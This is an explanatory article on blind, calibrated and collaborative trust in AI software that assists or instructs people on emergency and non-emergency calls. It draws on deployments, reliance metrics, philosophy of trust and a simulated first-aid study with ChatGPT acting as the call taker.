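# Blind Trust and Collaborative Trust in AI Teammates During Emergency Response

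## How an emergency call works and where AI takes part

Trust in AI teammates is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. An AI teammate has a role in a shared task, where its actions and a person's depend on each other. Researchers disagree about whether software should be called a "teammate". In an emergency, a person may follow the AI's guidance when it is wrong or disregard it when it is right, and either mistake can be fatal. Blind trust does not change in response to evidence that the guidance may be wrong. With collaborative trust, the person works with the AI but still feels able to take the initiative or reassess what it proposes.

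Both mistakes can happen on an emergency telephone call. The number 9-1-1 came into use in North America in the late 1960s. *Supporting Callers' Needs in Crisis* (Zhang, Bhadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has changed little for decades, in which a trained call taker asks the caller questions, judges the situation and decides what help to send. Some call takers now work with AI software that listens and makes suggestions, and on some non-emergency lines, AI answers the calls.

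### The course of a medical call

Suppose a man collapses at home and his daughter dials 9-1-1. Her call goes to the local public safety answering point, the centre that takes 9-1-1 calls. The call taker usually asks first where the emergency is, because a crew can set out once it has an address, even if the problem is still unclear. The phone network supplies an estimated position, but for a mobile phone the estimate may point to the wrong building or fail to identify the floor, so the call taker asks anyway.

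The call taker then asks scripted questions, such as what happened, how old the patient is, and whether he is awake and breathing. The questions follow a protocol in which each answer determines the next question, and they lead to a classification of the problem's type and urgency. This step leaves the most room for interpretation. For example, the daughter may report that her father is making a snoring sound. A layperson can easily take that for breathing, while a trained listener may recognise agonal gasps, the irregular breaths that can continue for some minutes after a heart has stopped. Chest compressions should start at once if the call taker hears the sound as gasping, but if they hear it as breathing, they will ask more questions first.

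The classification determines which vehicles go and how fast. In larger centres, the call taker types the details into a computer-aided dispatch system and keeps asking questions while a colleague, the dispatcher, sends the ambulance. In small centres, one person does both jobs. News reports tend to use "dispatcher" for anyone working in the room. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Ramos writes that the core model, in which a human answers, enters the details, sets the priority and dispatches, has hardly changed since the 1980s.

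The call taker gives first-aid instructions while the ambulance is on its way. For a suspected cardiac arrest, the call taker tells the daughter to lay her father flat on his back on the floor, put both hands on the centre of his chest and push hard and fast, and may count aloud to help her keep the rhythm. She is the only person treating him until the crew reaches him and takes over, which is normally when the call ends.

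### What a voice line leaves out

The call taker hears words, tone and background noise, and perhaps the patient's breathing if the daughter holds the phone close, but cannot see skin colour, chest movement or the position of her hands. The daughter sees these things but may not know which of them matter. She cannot see the call taker's screen, so she does not know whether an ambulance has left and may well think the questions are delaying it. Software that listens to the call receives the same sound as the call taker and cannot see the room either, though its developers may have trained it on many earlier calls.

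To learn what callers had found difficult, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 253 people who had called 9-1-1 for a medical emergency in the United States, interviewed 12 callers, and ran five design workshops with 12 participants, a few of whom had taken part in the earlier stages. Callers faced language and cultural barriers and had trouble conveying their precise location and the circumstances around it. Those who called on behalf of someone else struggled to give that person's medical history. Callers also knew too little about whether and how help was coming, and they wanted reassurance as well as information while they waited.

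The survey sample is narrow. Zhang and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two online platforms for paid tasks. Of the 253 respondents, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree and only five were 65 or older. Only two described their English as "not too fluent" or "not fluent at all", so the sample includes almost none of the people most affected by a language barrier.

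The study lists AI-assisted triage, in which software helps judge how urgent a case is, as a design opportunity alongside real-time translation and communication by video and text. The researchers examined translation more closely. They showed workshop groups storyboards of four concepts (translation, video calling, location sharing and ambulance tracking), and participants ranked each one and discussed its drawbacks. The storyboards did not cover AI triage, and the study did not put anyone on a call with an AI. The study is reasonable evidence that callers are open to the idea, but it doesn't show how they would behave if an AI gave them instructions.

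Video would let call takers see some of what callers see. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues review, 17 former callers thought video would help them show what was happening, but they were uneasy about consent and being recorded. Researchers in Norwegian control centres found that live video improved situational awareness but added manual work, which can cause delay.

### What AI does on emergency and non-emergency lines

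A framework from aviation and automation research helps to classify the jobs AI does in these centres. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-level scale for decisions and actions. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the option within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, if at all.

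Transcription and translation automate the acquisition of information. The software turns speech into text, or one language into another, and the call taker does the rest. If the software gets a house number wrong, the ambulance can still go to the wrong address. A call taker who does not speak the caller's language also has no direct way to notice a mistranslation of speech or of a text message to 9-1-1.

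AI alert systems automate the analysis of a call. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), describes a system at Hamilton County 911 in Tennessee that detects keywords during calls and alerts a supervisor, who can then monitor the call live. Similarly, AI software for cardiac arrest looks for signs of an arrest in the conversation and warns the call taker. In both cases, a human must still decide how to respond to the alert.

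Some tools also propose what to do. Snohomish County in Washington State is piloting Cora, from the Seattle company Aurelian, which logs notes and addresses during 9-1-1 calls and shows the call taker guides and questions for the type of emergency. According to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, Cora does not replace the protocol or tell call takers what to ask. But showing a question at the right moment comes close to suggesting that the call taker ask it. Cora is probably between levels 2 and 4.

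A clearer case of level 4 may exist in Seattle. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI* describes software from Corti that listens to all the fire department's medical 9-1-1 calls and suggests which callers could go to a nurse line instead of a rapid response, while humans make the final decision. The article is a summary produced partly with AI tools and carries a warning about mistakes, so its details need confirmation.

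On non-emergency lines, AI already acts without a human's approval. Ava, another Aurelian product, has answered Snohomish County's non-emergency line since 2024 and has handled more than 220,000 calls about matters such as noise and fireworks. It transfers callers to a human if it identifies an emergency or they ask for one. In Norfolk, Virginia, callers to the non-emergency number speak in ordinary sentences to an AI with a female-sounding voice. WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* reports that the AI handles over 40% of these calls. The city's 9-1-1 manager thinks this could eventually speed up emergency response, but gave no data showing that it has. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a phased rollout, with multilingual support, at Westcomm Regional Dispatch.

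Intrado (2026), a supplier of emergency-call technology, states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources, close an incident or make any other real-world decision without explicit human authorisation. Practice is looser on non-emergency lines. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that a system nicknamed Lezle in Craighead County, Arkansas, took close to 5,000 calls and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. In its early days, it told some people who phoned about car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to any car accident. A system can make this error without the power to dispatch, because directing a caller to a web form is in effect a decision not to send an officer.

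Craighead County uses trigger words as a safeguard. A dispatcher there told reporters that "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" can send a caller straight to a human. A person can describe a car crash without using any of the three, so this kind of safeguard depends on callers choosing the right words. Separate emergency and non-emergency lines have a similar limit, because some people call the non-emergency number about an emergency.

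An autonomous AI call taker would question and instruct the caller without a human approving each turn. AI systems on non-emergency lines already do this for records requests and noise complaints. For 9-1-1 calls, it has been proposed and studied in a simulation, and Ramos describes it as a future development. He also reports that panels of law enforcement professionals and community members discussed AI in 9-1-1 systems in May 2025. They worried about system failures, misread information, cyberattacks and whether the public would trust a computerised voice in a crisis. Many still concluded that careful use would bring more benefit than risk.

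### How many centres use AI

*Survey* (Carey, 2026), a December 2026 news article on the trade site EMS1, reports that 42% of 9-1-1 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. The figure comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Several of them may work at the same centre, so the percentage may not equal the share of centres. Intrado alone reports that it has moved nearly 3,500 answering points to newer network technology, so even if every respondent worked at a different centre, the survey could cover little more than a fifth of the country's centres.

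"Evaluating" is also vague. It could describe a centre that uses AI on every call or one whose managers have only seen a demonstration, so the share of centres where AI takes part in live calls is presumably well below 42%. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

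Other figures measure different things. Intrado, which sells to 9-1-1 professionals, counts individual people and claims that nearly half already use AI. The 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1 survey, which had 1,379 respondents according to Police1, also produced a figure of 42%. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that this was the share not yet using AI but interested in doing so. Among those in the survey who had adopted AI, one in four used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. So in 2025 the most common uses left judgement with the call taker.

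The use of AI on non-emergency calls has grown quickly. NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers*, a 2024 summary, reported that fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI, all of them on non-emergency calls. Aurelian's chief executive now says that Ava alone runs in about 15 states and in about 40% of departments in Washington State. These are the vendor's own figures, but the increase would be large even if they were considerably overstated.

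### The advised professional and the instructed caller

On an emergency call, AI software can advise the trained call taker or give instructions to the untrained caller.

The call taker knows the protocol and can compare an AI suggestion with it. She has the authority to ignore the suggestion, and she answers to her employer for the result. Because she uses the same tool on every shift, she also has a chance to learn where it tends to go wrong, if someone tells her how the cases turned out. But she cannot see the patient, so if she doubts an alert for cardiac arrest, she can only ask the caller another question.

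The caller can see whether her father's chest is rising, and she will notice at once if the AI repeats the wrong address, but she usually cannot tell whether an instruction is medically sound. She may never have used the system before, in which case she has no experience of its errors. She has no official authority to overrule anything, yet nothing is done for the patient unless she does it. She can refuse, hang up or, where the system allows it, ask for a human.

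The crash reports in Craighead County show how much this matters. The callers knew there had been a crash, but they had no particular reason to know that the county sends an officer to every one. The instruction to go online may therefore not have sounded wrong to them, though a dispatcher recognised the error immediately. If the system had misheard the name of the road, the callers would have been better placed than the dispatcher to notice.

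A call taker can therefore check an AI mainly against rules and experience, while a caller can check it mainly against what is in front of her. Evidence about professionals who overrule their software does not necessarily apply to members of the public who obey it, and a design that helps one group catch errors may not help the other.

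## What blind, calibrated and collaborative trust mean

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research on trust in machines builds on human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that another agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) begins its chapter on trust with this definition. The daughter whose father has collapsed is vulnerable because he may die if the guidance is bad, and uncertain because she cannot tell beforehand whether it will be.

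In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) compare this definition with six others and find that they share the same elements. A person expects a particular agent to act in a way that turns out well for them, and they run a risk if it does not. But a caller who has never dealt with an AI call taker may trust 9-1-1 as a service and extend that trust to whatever answers.

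Reliance means acting on another agent's guidance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that reliance, unlike an attitude, can be observed directly. If the AI tells the daughter to push on the centre of the chest and she does, she has relied on it, whatever she thinks of it.

People can rely on an AI without trusting it. A caller may suspect that the AI has misunderstood her but still follow its instructions because nobody else is there to help. People can also trust an AI but not rely on it in a particular instance. Another caller may think highly of the AI but ignore its instruction to fetch the defibrillator from the lobby, because she walked past the cabinet that morning and it was empty. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since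 time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. All three are present in an emergency call.

Trust is a person's attitude toward an AI, while trustworthiness is a property of the AI itself. A caller may trust an AI that has a calm voice but often mishears addresses, or hang up on an accurate one because it sounds like a machine. Lee and See divided trustworthiness into performance (how reliable and accurate the system is), process (whether the way it works suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). McGrath and colleagues trace these to an older model of trust between people, which used ability, integrity and benevolence. Software has no goodwill, so the designers' intentions take the place of benevolence.

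These distinctions affect what a study can prove, because researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire after the task, and the answers are a rough guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which did not concern emergencies, found that people's stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and reached the stronger conclusion that trust scores do not show whether people follow an AI at the right times. So researchers cannot infer that callers obeyed an AI call taker because they trusted it, or that they trusted it because they obeyed.

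### Blind trust

Trust is blind if evidence against the guidance would not change it, and for long stretches no such evidence may appear.

A person can trust blindly even when following good advice and getting a good result. Suppose two callers each follow nine correct instructions from an AI, which then tells them to move their hands from the patient's chest to his stomach. Both remember from television that the hands go on the chest. One asks whether the AI really meant the stomach, while the other moves her hands. An observer could not have told the two apart during the first nine instructions, but the second caller was already trusting blindly.

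*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from 65 articles, including the related idea of "warranted" trust. Some researchers call trust warranted when the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the AI can do would change the trust. Blind trust is not warranted in this sense, because it would stay the same if the AI got worse.

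Blind trust is different from over-trust, which Mehrotra and colleagues define as trust that exceeds the AI's actual trustworthiness. Someone who has complete faith in a system that is right 99% of the time over-trusts it only slightly, but her trust is blind if she would have the same faith in a system that is right half the time. A caller who expects far too much of an AI at the start over-trusts it, but not blindly if she revises her opinion at its first odd remark.

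Concern about blind trust is older than modern AI. Mehrotra and colleagues describe early work by Knee and Schryver, who wrote of "blind reliance" when operators accept a machine's actions without questioning them. Knee and Schryver thought it came partly from consistent, reliable performance on tasks the operator did not fully understand. If they were right, a better AI call taker could produce more blind trust, since callers would see it fail less often and most could not judge its medical instructions.

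Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, describe a related category in philosophy called non-evidential trust, which rests on a feeling of optimism about someone's good nature. The term describes where trust comes from, not whether it is blind. A first-time caller has almost no evidence about the AI that answers, so her trust has to start from something else. It becomes blind only if it persists when evidence against the AI's guidance appears.

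The person must also have access to that evidence. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no detectable pattern. If an AI gives a caller a wrong instruction and nothing she can see, hear or remember contradicts it, her obedience is weak evidence of blind trust. To demonstrate blind trust, an experimenter has to show that the participant could have noticed the error.

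Automation bias, a closely related term, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It describes a pattern in decisions and can have causes other than trust, such as fatigue or the effort of checking.

### Calibrated trust and its limits

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the AI is in the situation at hand. It was the most common term for well-judged trust in the articles that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed. They treat calibration as a process of correcting too much or too little trust over repeated interactions. A one-time caller cannot go through that process, so any calibration she has must come from what other people tell her.

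Even trust that perfectly matches an AI's average reliability leaves a serious gap. Suppose an AI gives 100 instructions, 90 of them right, and that a person who overrides an instruction always does the right thing if the instruction was wrong and the wrong thing if it was right.

| How the person behaves | Wrong instructions overridden (of 10) | Right instructions overridden (of 90) | Right actions (of 100) |
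|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 10 at random | 1 on average | 9 on average | 82 on average |
| Overrides selectively | 8 | 5 | 93 |

The person who overrides at random follows 90% of the instructions from an AI that is right 90% of the time, so her reliance matches its reliability. She still does worse than the person who follows everything, because most of the instructions are right and most of her overrides replace a right action with a wrong one. The selective person overrides 13 instructions, more than the AI gets wrong, but does best because most of the instructions she overrides are wrong.

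Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule. The AI's accuracy is the share of instructions that people rightly follow plus the share that they wrongly override. The accuracy of the final actions is the share that people rightly follow plus the share that they rightly override. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = right overrides − wrong overrides

The selective person overrides 8 wrong instructions and 5 right ones, a net gain of 3, while the random one overrides 1 wrong instruction and 9 right ones, a net loss of 8. A person improves on the AI only by overriding more wrong instructions than right ones, which gets harder as the AI gets better. With 90 right instructions for every 10 wrong ones, the person must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong instruction as a right one.

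Catching 8 errors out of 10 is optimistic. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people overrode 35.1% of the AI's wrong recommendations and followed 81.6% of the right ones, so they were only about twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At those rates, the 100 instructions would lead to about 77 right actions, 13 fewer than blind following. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode about 40% of wrong advice. Someone who caught 4 of the 10 errors would do better than blind following only if they overrode fewer than 4 of the 90 right instructions. Neither experiment involved emergency calls, and a caller may spot a wrong address far more often than these people spotted wrong advice. But the results are a good reason to doubt that encouraging people to override an accurate AI will help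 by itself.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also shows how an average can mislead. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people responded appropriately by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the study provides no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, people can improve their results just by agreeing with it more often.

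The example simplifies first aid in two ways. It treats overriding a wrong instruction as taking the right action, but a caller who correctly refuses to press on the stomach may still press in the wrong place on the chest. It also counts all errors equally, although one wrong instruction to stop chest compressions could do more harm than several poor suggestions about blankets. A person who catches only that error may be more useful than the table implies.

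Lee and See anticipated part of the problem by describing resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A call taker whose trust has good resolution might accept the software's transcript of a clear speaker but check it closely when the caller has a strong accent. The National Academies add that studies have produced conflicting results about calibration and that it does not guarantee better performance. If a person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, calibrating her trust well does not help, because her own judgement is no better in the cases where she should doubt the AI.

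### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, case by case. Under-reliance means not following right guidance, and over-reliance means following wrong guidance. Later evidence on professionals and AI alerts shows that under-reliance occurs. Because people can err in both directions, Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios. Each requires the person to make a judgement, see the AI's advice and then judge again.

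Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all such cases

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

RSR = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all such cases

Suppose a call taker listens to recorded calls and decides whether each patient is in cardiac arrest, then sees the AI's answer. In 20 calls she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so her RAIR is 0.6. In 10 calls she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7, so her RSR is 0.7. A perfect score is 1 on both. Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR.

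When the AI in *Beyond Recommender* (2024) played devil's advocate, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. A single score could hide this trade-off.

Schemmer and colleagues measured these ratios in an online experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants kept a correct answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time (RSR) but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only about 30% of the time (RAIR). When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its advice, RAIR rose to about 39%, while RSR did not change significantly. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, a much higher error rate than would be acceptable on an emergency line.

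They also set a stricter standard for the overall result, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Participants in the hotel experiment did not meet this standard, since their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones. A person can thus make many good individual choices about an AI and still not rely on it appropriately in this sense.

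The ratios fit a novice badly because a caller with no first-aid training has no opinion on how deep to push or whether to use a tourniquet until the AI raises it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states the assumption behind them, that the human can form their own prediction about each case. A researcher could make the daughter guess first, but the ratios would then measure whether she kept or changed those guesses. On a real call, asking for a guess would also waste time, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer. They also point out that in many real decisions, people don't make an independent judgement before the AI advises them.

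Yet most of the evidence comes from experiments that require such a judgement. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used this sequence, and that 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience. Most of the studies measured each decision separately, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes during a conversation.

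Both ratios count only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at the start, so they also leave out shared mistakes, which are especially dangerous on the telephone. If the daughter and the AI both mistake her father's gasps for breathing, the case enters neither ratio. Schemmer and colleagues exclude agreement deliberately, because an observer cannot tell whether someone who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. That makes sense for measuring reliance, but a low rate of over-reliance by their method would not show that an AI call taker was safe.

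The method works better for matters that a caller can judge herself, such as whether her father's chest is rising or which street she is on. A study could record her answer before the AI states its own and then see which one she settles on. It could not test in this way whether she should have doubted the medical instructions.

### Collaborative trust

In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) describe a simulation in which untrained people followed an AI call taker's instructions. They then recommend that designers aim for "a collaborative form of trust", in which people feel confident taking the initiative or reassessing guidance. They did not measure this form of trust. Their questionnaire gave each participant a trust score from 5 to 25, and a person could score 25 with either blind or collaborative trust.

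McGrath and colleagues use a similar term, "collaborative human-AI trust", differently, to mean any trust that develops within a lasting team of people and AI. Their framework describes how this trust forms and changes, but does not single out the willingness to question that interests Grace and colleagues.

A person's trust is calibrated when it is at the right level. A well-calibrated caller may realise that the AI has probably made a mistake and still do nothing about it. Collaborative trust adds the standing, ability and confidence to act on that doubt.

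A caller has standing when questioning the AI is part of her role and she knows it. She may instead believe that an objection will delay the ambulance, or that the AI's instructions carry the authority of the emergency service. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Mehrotra and colleagues quote, calls trust "well placed" only when people understand what someone proposes and are "in a position to refuse or choose". By that standard, a caller who thinks she must obey cannot place her trust well, even if the instructions are good.

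Ability requires that the caller can notice something relevant, such as blood soaking through the cloth, and that the AI can take it into account. The National Academies call the AI's part directability, the capacity of each party to influence what the other does. They recommend more research on it because explanations alone do not let a person change what an AI does. If the daughter says that her father is too heavy to move and the AI repeats that she should lay him on the floor, she understands the AI but has no influence over it.

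Confidence is the part that Grace and colleagues mention explicitly. A nurse who phones about a stranger in the street may know enough to correct the AI and be allowed to do so, but hold back because she assumes it has information she lacks. Confidence also needs good judgement. A caller who feels free to override the AI but cannot tell good instructions from bad ones is like the random overrider, who takes 82 right actions instead of 90.

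A researcher could look for collaborative trust by having the AI make an error that participants are able to notice, such as repeating the wrong address. Participants who corrected the AI and then carried on working with it would be showing collaborative trust. Asking the others afterwards whether they had noticed the error would separate those who missed it from those who noticed but kept quiet, whose silence could not be explained by a lack of evidence.

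### A caller who doubts and a caller who panics

Suppose the AI mistakes the father's gasping for normal breathing and tells the daughter to roll him on his side. She has read that gasping can be a sign of cardiac arrest, so she thinks the instruction is wrong, but she rolls him over anyway. On a recording she would look just like someone who trusted the AI blindly. But her trust did respond to the evidence, and she relied on the AI without trusting this instruction. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that earlier research has found people accepting AI advice despite reservations about the system, so her behaviour would not be unusual.

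Designing the AI to give her more information about its error rate would help her little, since she already suspects an error. She would benefit from a chance to say so and from an AI that could respond.

If her doubt is vague and the AI is right nine times out of ten, following it may well be the best choice, especially when arguing would take time. Collaborative trust requires that she be able to raise her doubts, not that she act on every one. In this case, she had a specific reason to speak up.

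Now suppose the AI has correctly told her to start chest compressions. A rib cracks under her hands and she stops in horror, although the AI tells her to continue. She has overridden the AI without reassessing its instruction, so someone who counts overrides as a sign of independence might wrongly credit her with it. A cracked rib is a known effect of compressions and gives her no reason to think they are wrong. Her behaviour is under-reliance, but it may not come from a loss of trust, because she may still believe the AI is right and be unable to make herself go on.

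If the instruction had been wrong, her panic would have led to the right action by luck, just as blind trust does when the AI is right. We therefore cannot classify either caller by the outcome alone. Grace and colleagues' description needs to be extended slightly to say that the person should have a reason for taking the initiative and should be able to return to following the AI if that reason turns out to be bad.

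### Can trust keep questioning?

A philosopher might object that collaborative trust is a contradiction. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that one distinctive form of trust means no longer questioning whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without checking. If this is what trust is, a caller who keeps asking whether the AI is right does not trust it, and "collaborative trust" would actually be supervision.

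The objection is more interesting because Nguyen's account suits software well. Many philosophers tie trust to goodwill or responsiveness in the trusted party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted simply because its necessary conditions do not exist. If goodwill is one of those conditions, nobody can properly trust an AI call taker. Nguyen allows people to trust ropes and calendars, so on his account they can also trust an AI, but trusting it means they stop questioning it.

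One reply is that Nguyen adds the unquestioning attitude to the familiar forms of trust. Lee and See defined trust as an attitude of expecting help, and a person can expect help from someone while still checking what they say. For example, patients can trust a surgeon and still confirm which knee will be operated on.

It also matters what the person stops questioning. A climber can inspect her knot on the ground and then stop thinking about it on the wall. Similarly, the daughter can stop asking whether the AI is competent to guide chest compressions and still speak up when it reads back the wrong address. In *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, Carter treats trusting as a performance with an aim and distinguishes two levels of it, which he relates to assessing risk. Such an account allows for a person to trust at one level while staying alert to risk at another.

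These replies show that the idea is coherent, but Nguyen's point still matters in practice. Trust is valuable partly because it frees attention. McGrath and colleagues similarly observe that trust in human teams reduces the need for time-consuming monitoring. A caller who is pressing on a wound with both hands cannot also check each instruction, and she would be worse off if she tried. Collaborative trust can work in an emergency only if people question the AI occasionally, when something specific prompts them to.

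The climbing rope also differs from the AI call taker because the climber can examine it before she depends on it, and she may have used it many times. The caller first encounters the AI when she already needs it. If she immediately stops questioning it, she depends entirely on the emergency centre's and developers' checks.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Some critics think the word "teammate" encourages undue trust. The best known is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that designers should stop modelling computers on human partners and instead build powerful tools that people control. A teammate normally shares one's aims, cares about the result and can answer for a mistake. An AI call taker has no stake in whether the father lives, and its developers and the emergency centre have to answer for what it does. Callers who take the word literally may assume the AI is loyal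 to them when it isn't.

Some evidence supports part of this worry. McGrath and colleagues report that a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaplan and others found that human-centred language and human-like features help predict trust in AI. Neither makes an instruction more accurate, so they could raise trust without raising trustworthiness. But the finding concerns human-like design in general and does not isolate the effect of the word "teammate".

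Researchers who study human-AI teaming defend the term because it describes how the work is organised. Under the basic criteria that McGrath and colleagues take from O'Neill and others, at least one person and one autonomous machine agent pursue a shared objective, depend on each other to reach it, and contribute different capabilities. An emergency call with an AI call taker fits these criteria fairly well. The AI can supply the steps of first aid, and only the caller can see the patient and carry them out. The AI also asks the questions and gives the instructions, so "tool" would be an odd word for it.

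McGrath and colleagues add that teaming must extend beyond a single interaction, with the person and the machine responding to each other's feedback over time. The daughter and the AI are not a team by that criterion, since they deal with each other once, for a few minutes. A call taker and the software she uses on every shift might be. The criterion is a further reason to be cautious about the word "team" in cases like the daughter's, where the public is most exposed.

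Any assumption that teammates share goals also merits examination, according to the National Academies, which give HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of why. On a medical call, the daughter wants the fastest possible ambulance for her father, while the centre has to divide its ambulances among everyone who needs one. Software that suggests sending some callers to a nurse line serves the centre's wider aim, which may conflict with the caller's wishes. The daughter would have reason to question such a decision even if the AI made no factual error.

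The critics and defenders of the word "teammate" are partly talking about different uses of it. A researcher can call an AI a teammate to indicate that its actions and a person's depend on each other, and the system need not introduce itself to the public that way. But study participants can hear the term too. In the exit interview, Grace and colleagues asked people about their interaction with "your teammate", which may have influenced how they spoke of the AI. Researchers could test the critics' claim directly by introducing the same AI call taker to some callers as a teammate and to others as software, then comparing how often each group follows an error that they could have noticed.

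## Why callers follow an AI call taker even when it is wrong

Grace and colleagues recommended collaborative trust after watching 25 untrained people take first-aid instructions from an AI. Only five controlled the bleeding, yet the other 20 trusted the AI as much as those five did. The researchers concluded that people tend to defer to an AI that takes charge, even when its instructions are inaccurate or inconsistent. Experiments with robots in staged fires partly support this conclusion. But the behaviour on these simulated calls may have other explanations, some of which have little to do with trust.

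### A simulated call about a bleeding shoulder

Between February and April 2024, Grace and colleagues ran sessions with 12 women and 13 men, all students or staff at a large public university in the United States. Their average age was 24, and none had formal training in first aid or CPR. The researchers told each participant to work with ChatGPT on an emergency that required first aid, and said no other help would be available. They did not say what the emergency was.

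The participant then entered a cubicle and found a mannequin lying face down with a deep shoulder wound. A research assistant outside used a hand pump to push out fake blood in pulses, as a damaged artery would. A phone rang and ChatGPT answered as 9-1-1. A plug-in let it and the participant talk aloud as if on speakerphone.

Grace and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to act as a 9-1-1 call taker, assess the emergency by asking questions and provide "authoritative, lifesaving instruction" until first responders arrived. Each reply had to be under 30 words, include a follow-up question and be courteous and professional. The prompt did not require the AI to admit uncertainty or check that the caller had carried out an instruction properly. The researchers wanted to see how people work with a general-purpose language model in natural conversation, partly because people may turn to such models on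 their phones in an emergency. They were not trying to reproduce a professional call taker, who follows a precise script.

Trained evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5, based on whether the participant found the correct wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed on it firmly and kept pressing until the session ended. The researchers classed scores of 3 or more as high performance, and only those participants completed the task successfully. One participant scored 5, two scored 4, two scored 3, eleven scored 2 and nine scored 1.

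| | Successful (5 people) | Unsuccessful (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average first-aid score (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Average trust in the AI (5 to 25) | 18 | 18.6 |
| Average belief in own ability (10 to 40) | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Average workload (0 to 100) | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| AI told them to use a cloth | 4 | 19 |
| AI told them to apply pressure | 5 | 19 |
| AI told them to maintain pressure | 4 | 14 |
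| AI told them to reposition the body | 3 | 10 |
| AI told them to use or look for a tourniquet | 1 | 4 |

Participants' trust in the AI was a poor guide to how well they performed first aid. The woman who earned the only first aid score of 5 gave the AI 14 for trust, slightly below the middle of the scale, while a woman who scored 1 gave it the maximum of 25. Calculated from the individual scores in the paper, the correlation between first aid and trust is about −0.17. With so few participants, that is indistinguishable from zero, although the data would also fit a moderate tendency for worse performers to trust the AI more.

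The AI led every conversation. On average, it gave at least one command in 74% of its turns and asked a question in 62%. Participants made a statement in 91% of their turns, usually to answer the AI, and asked a question in 11%, but none ever gave the AI a command.

### A typical call in detail

Grace and colleagues reproduce one session as a typical example. The caller, participant 15, was a 20-year-old woman who later scored 2 for first aid and rated her trust in the AI at 18.

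She first reported that someone had been shot and was losing blood. Although the prompt allowed only one question at a time, the AI asked two at once, whether the person was conscious and breathing, and she answered "No."

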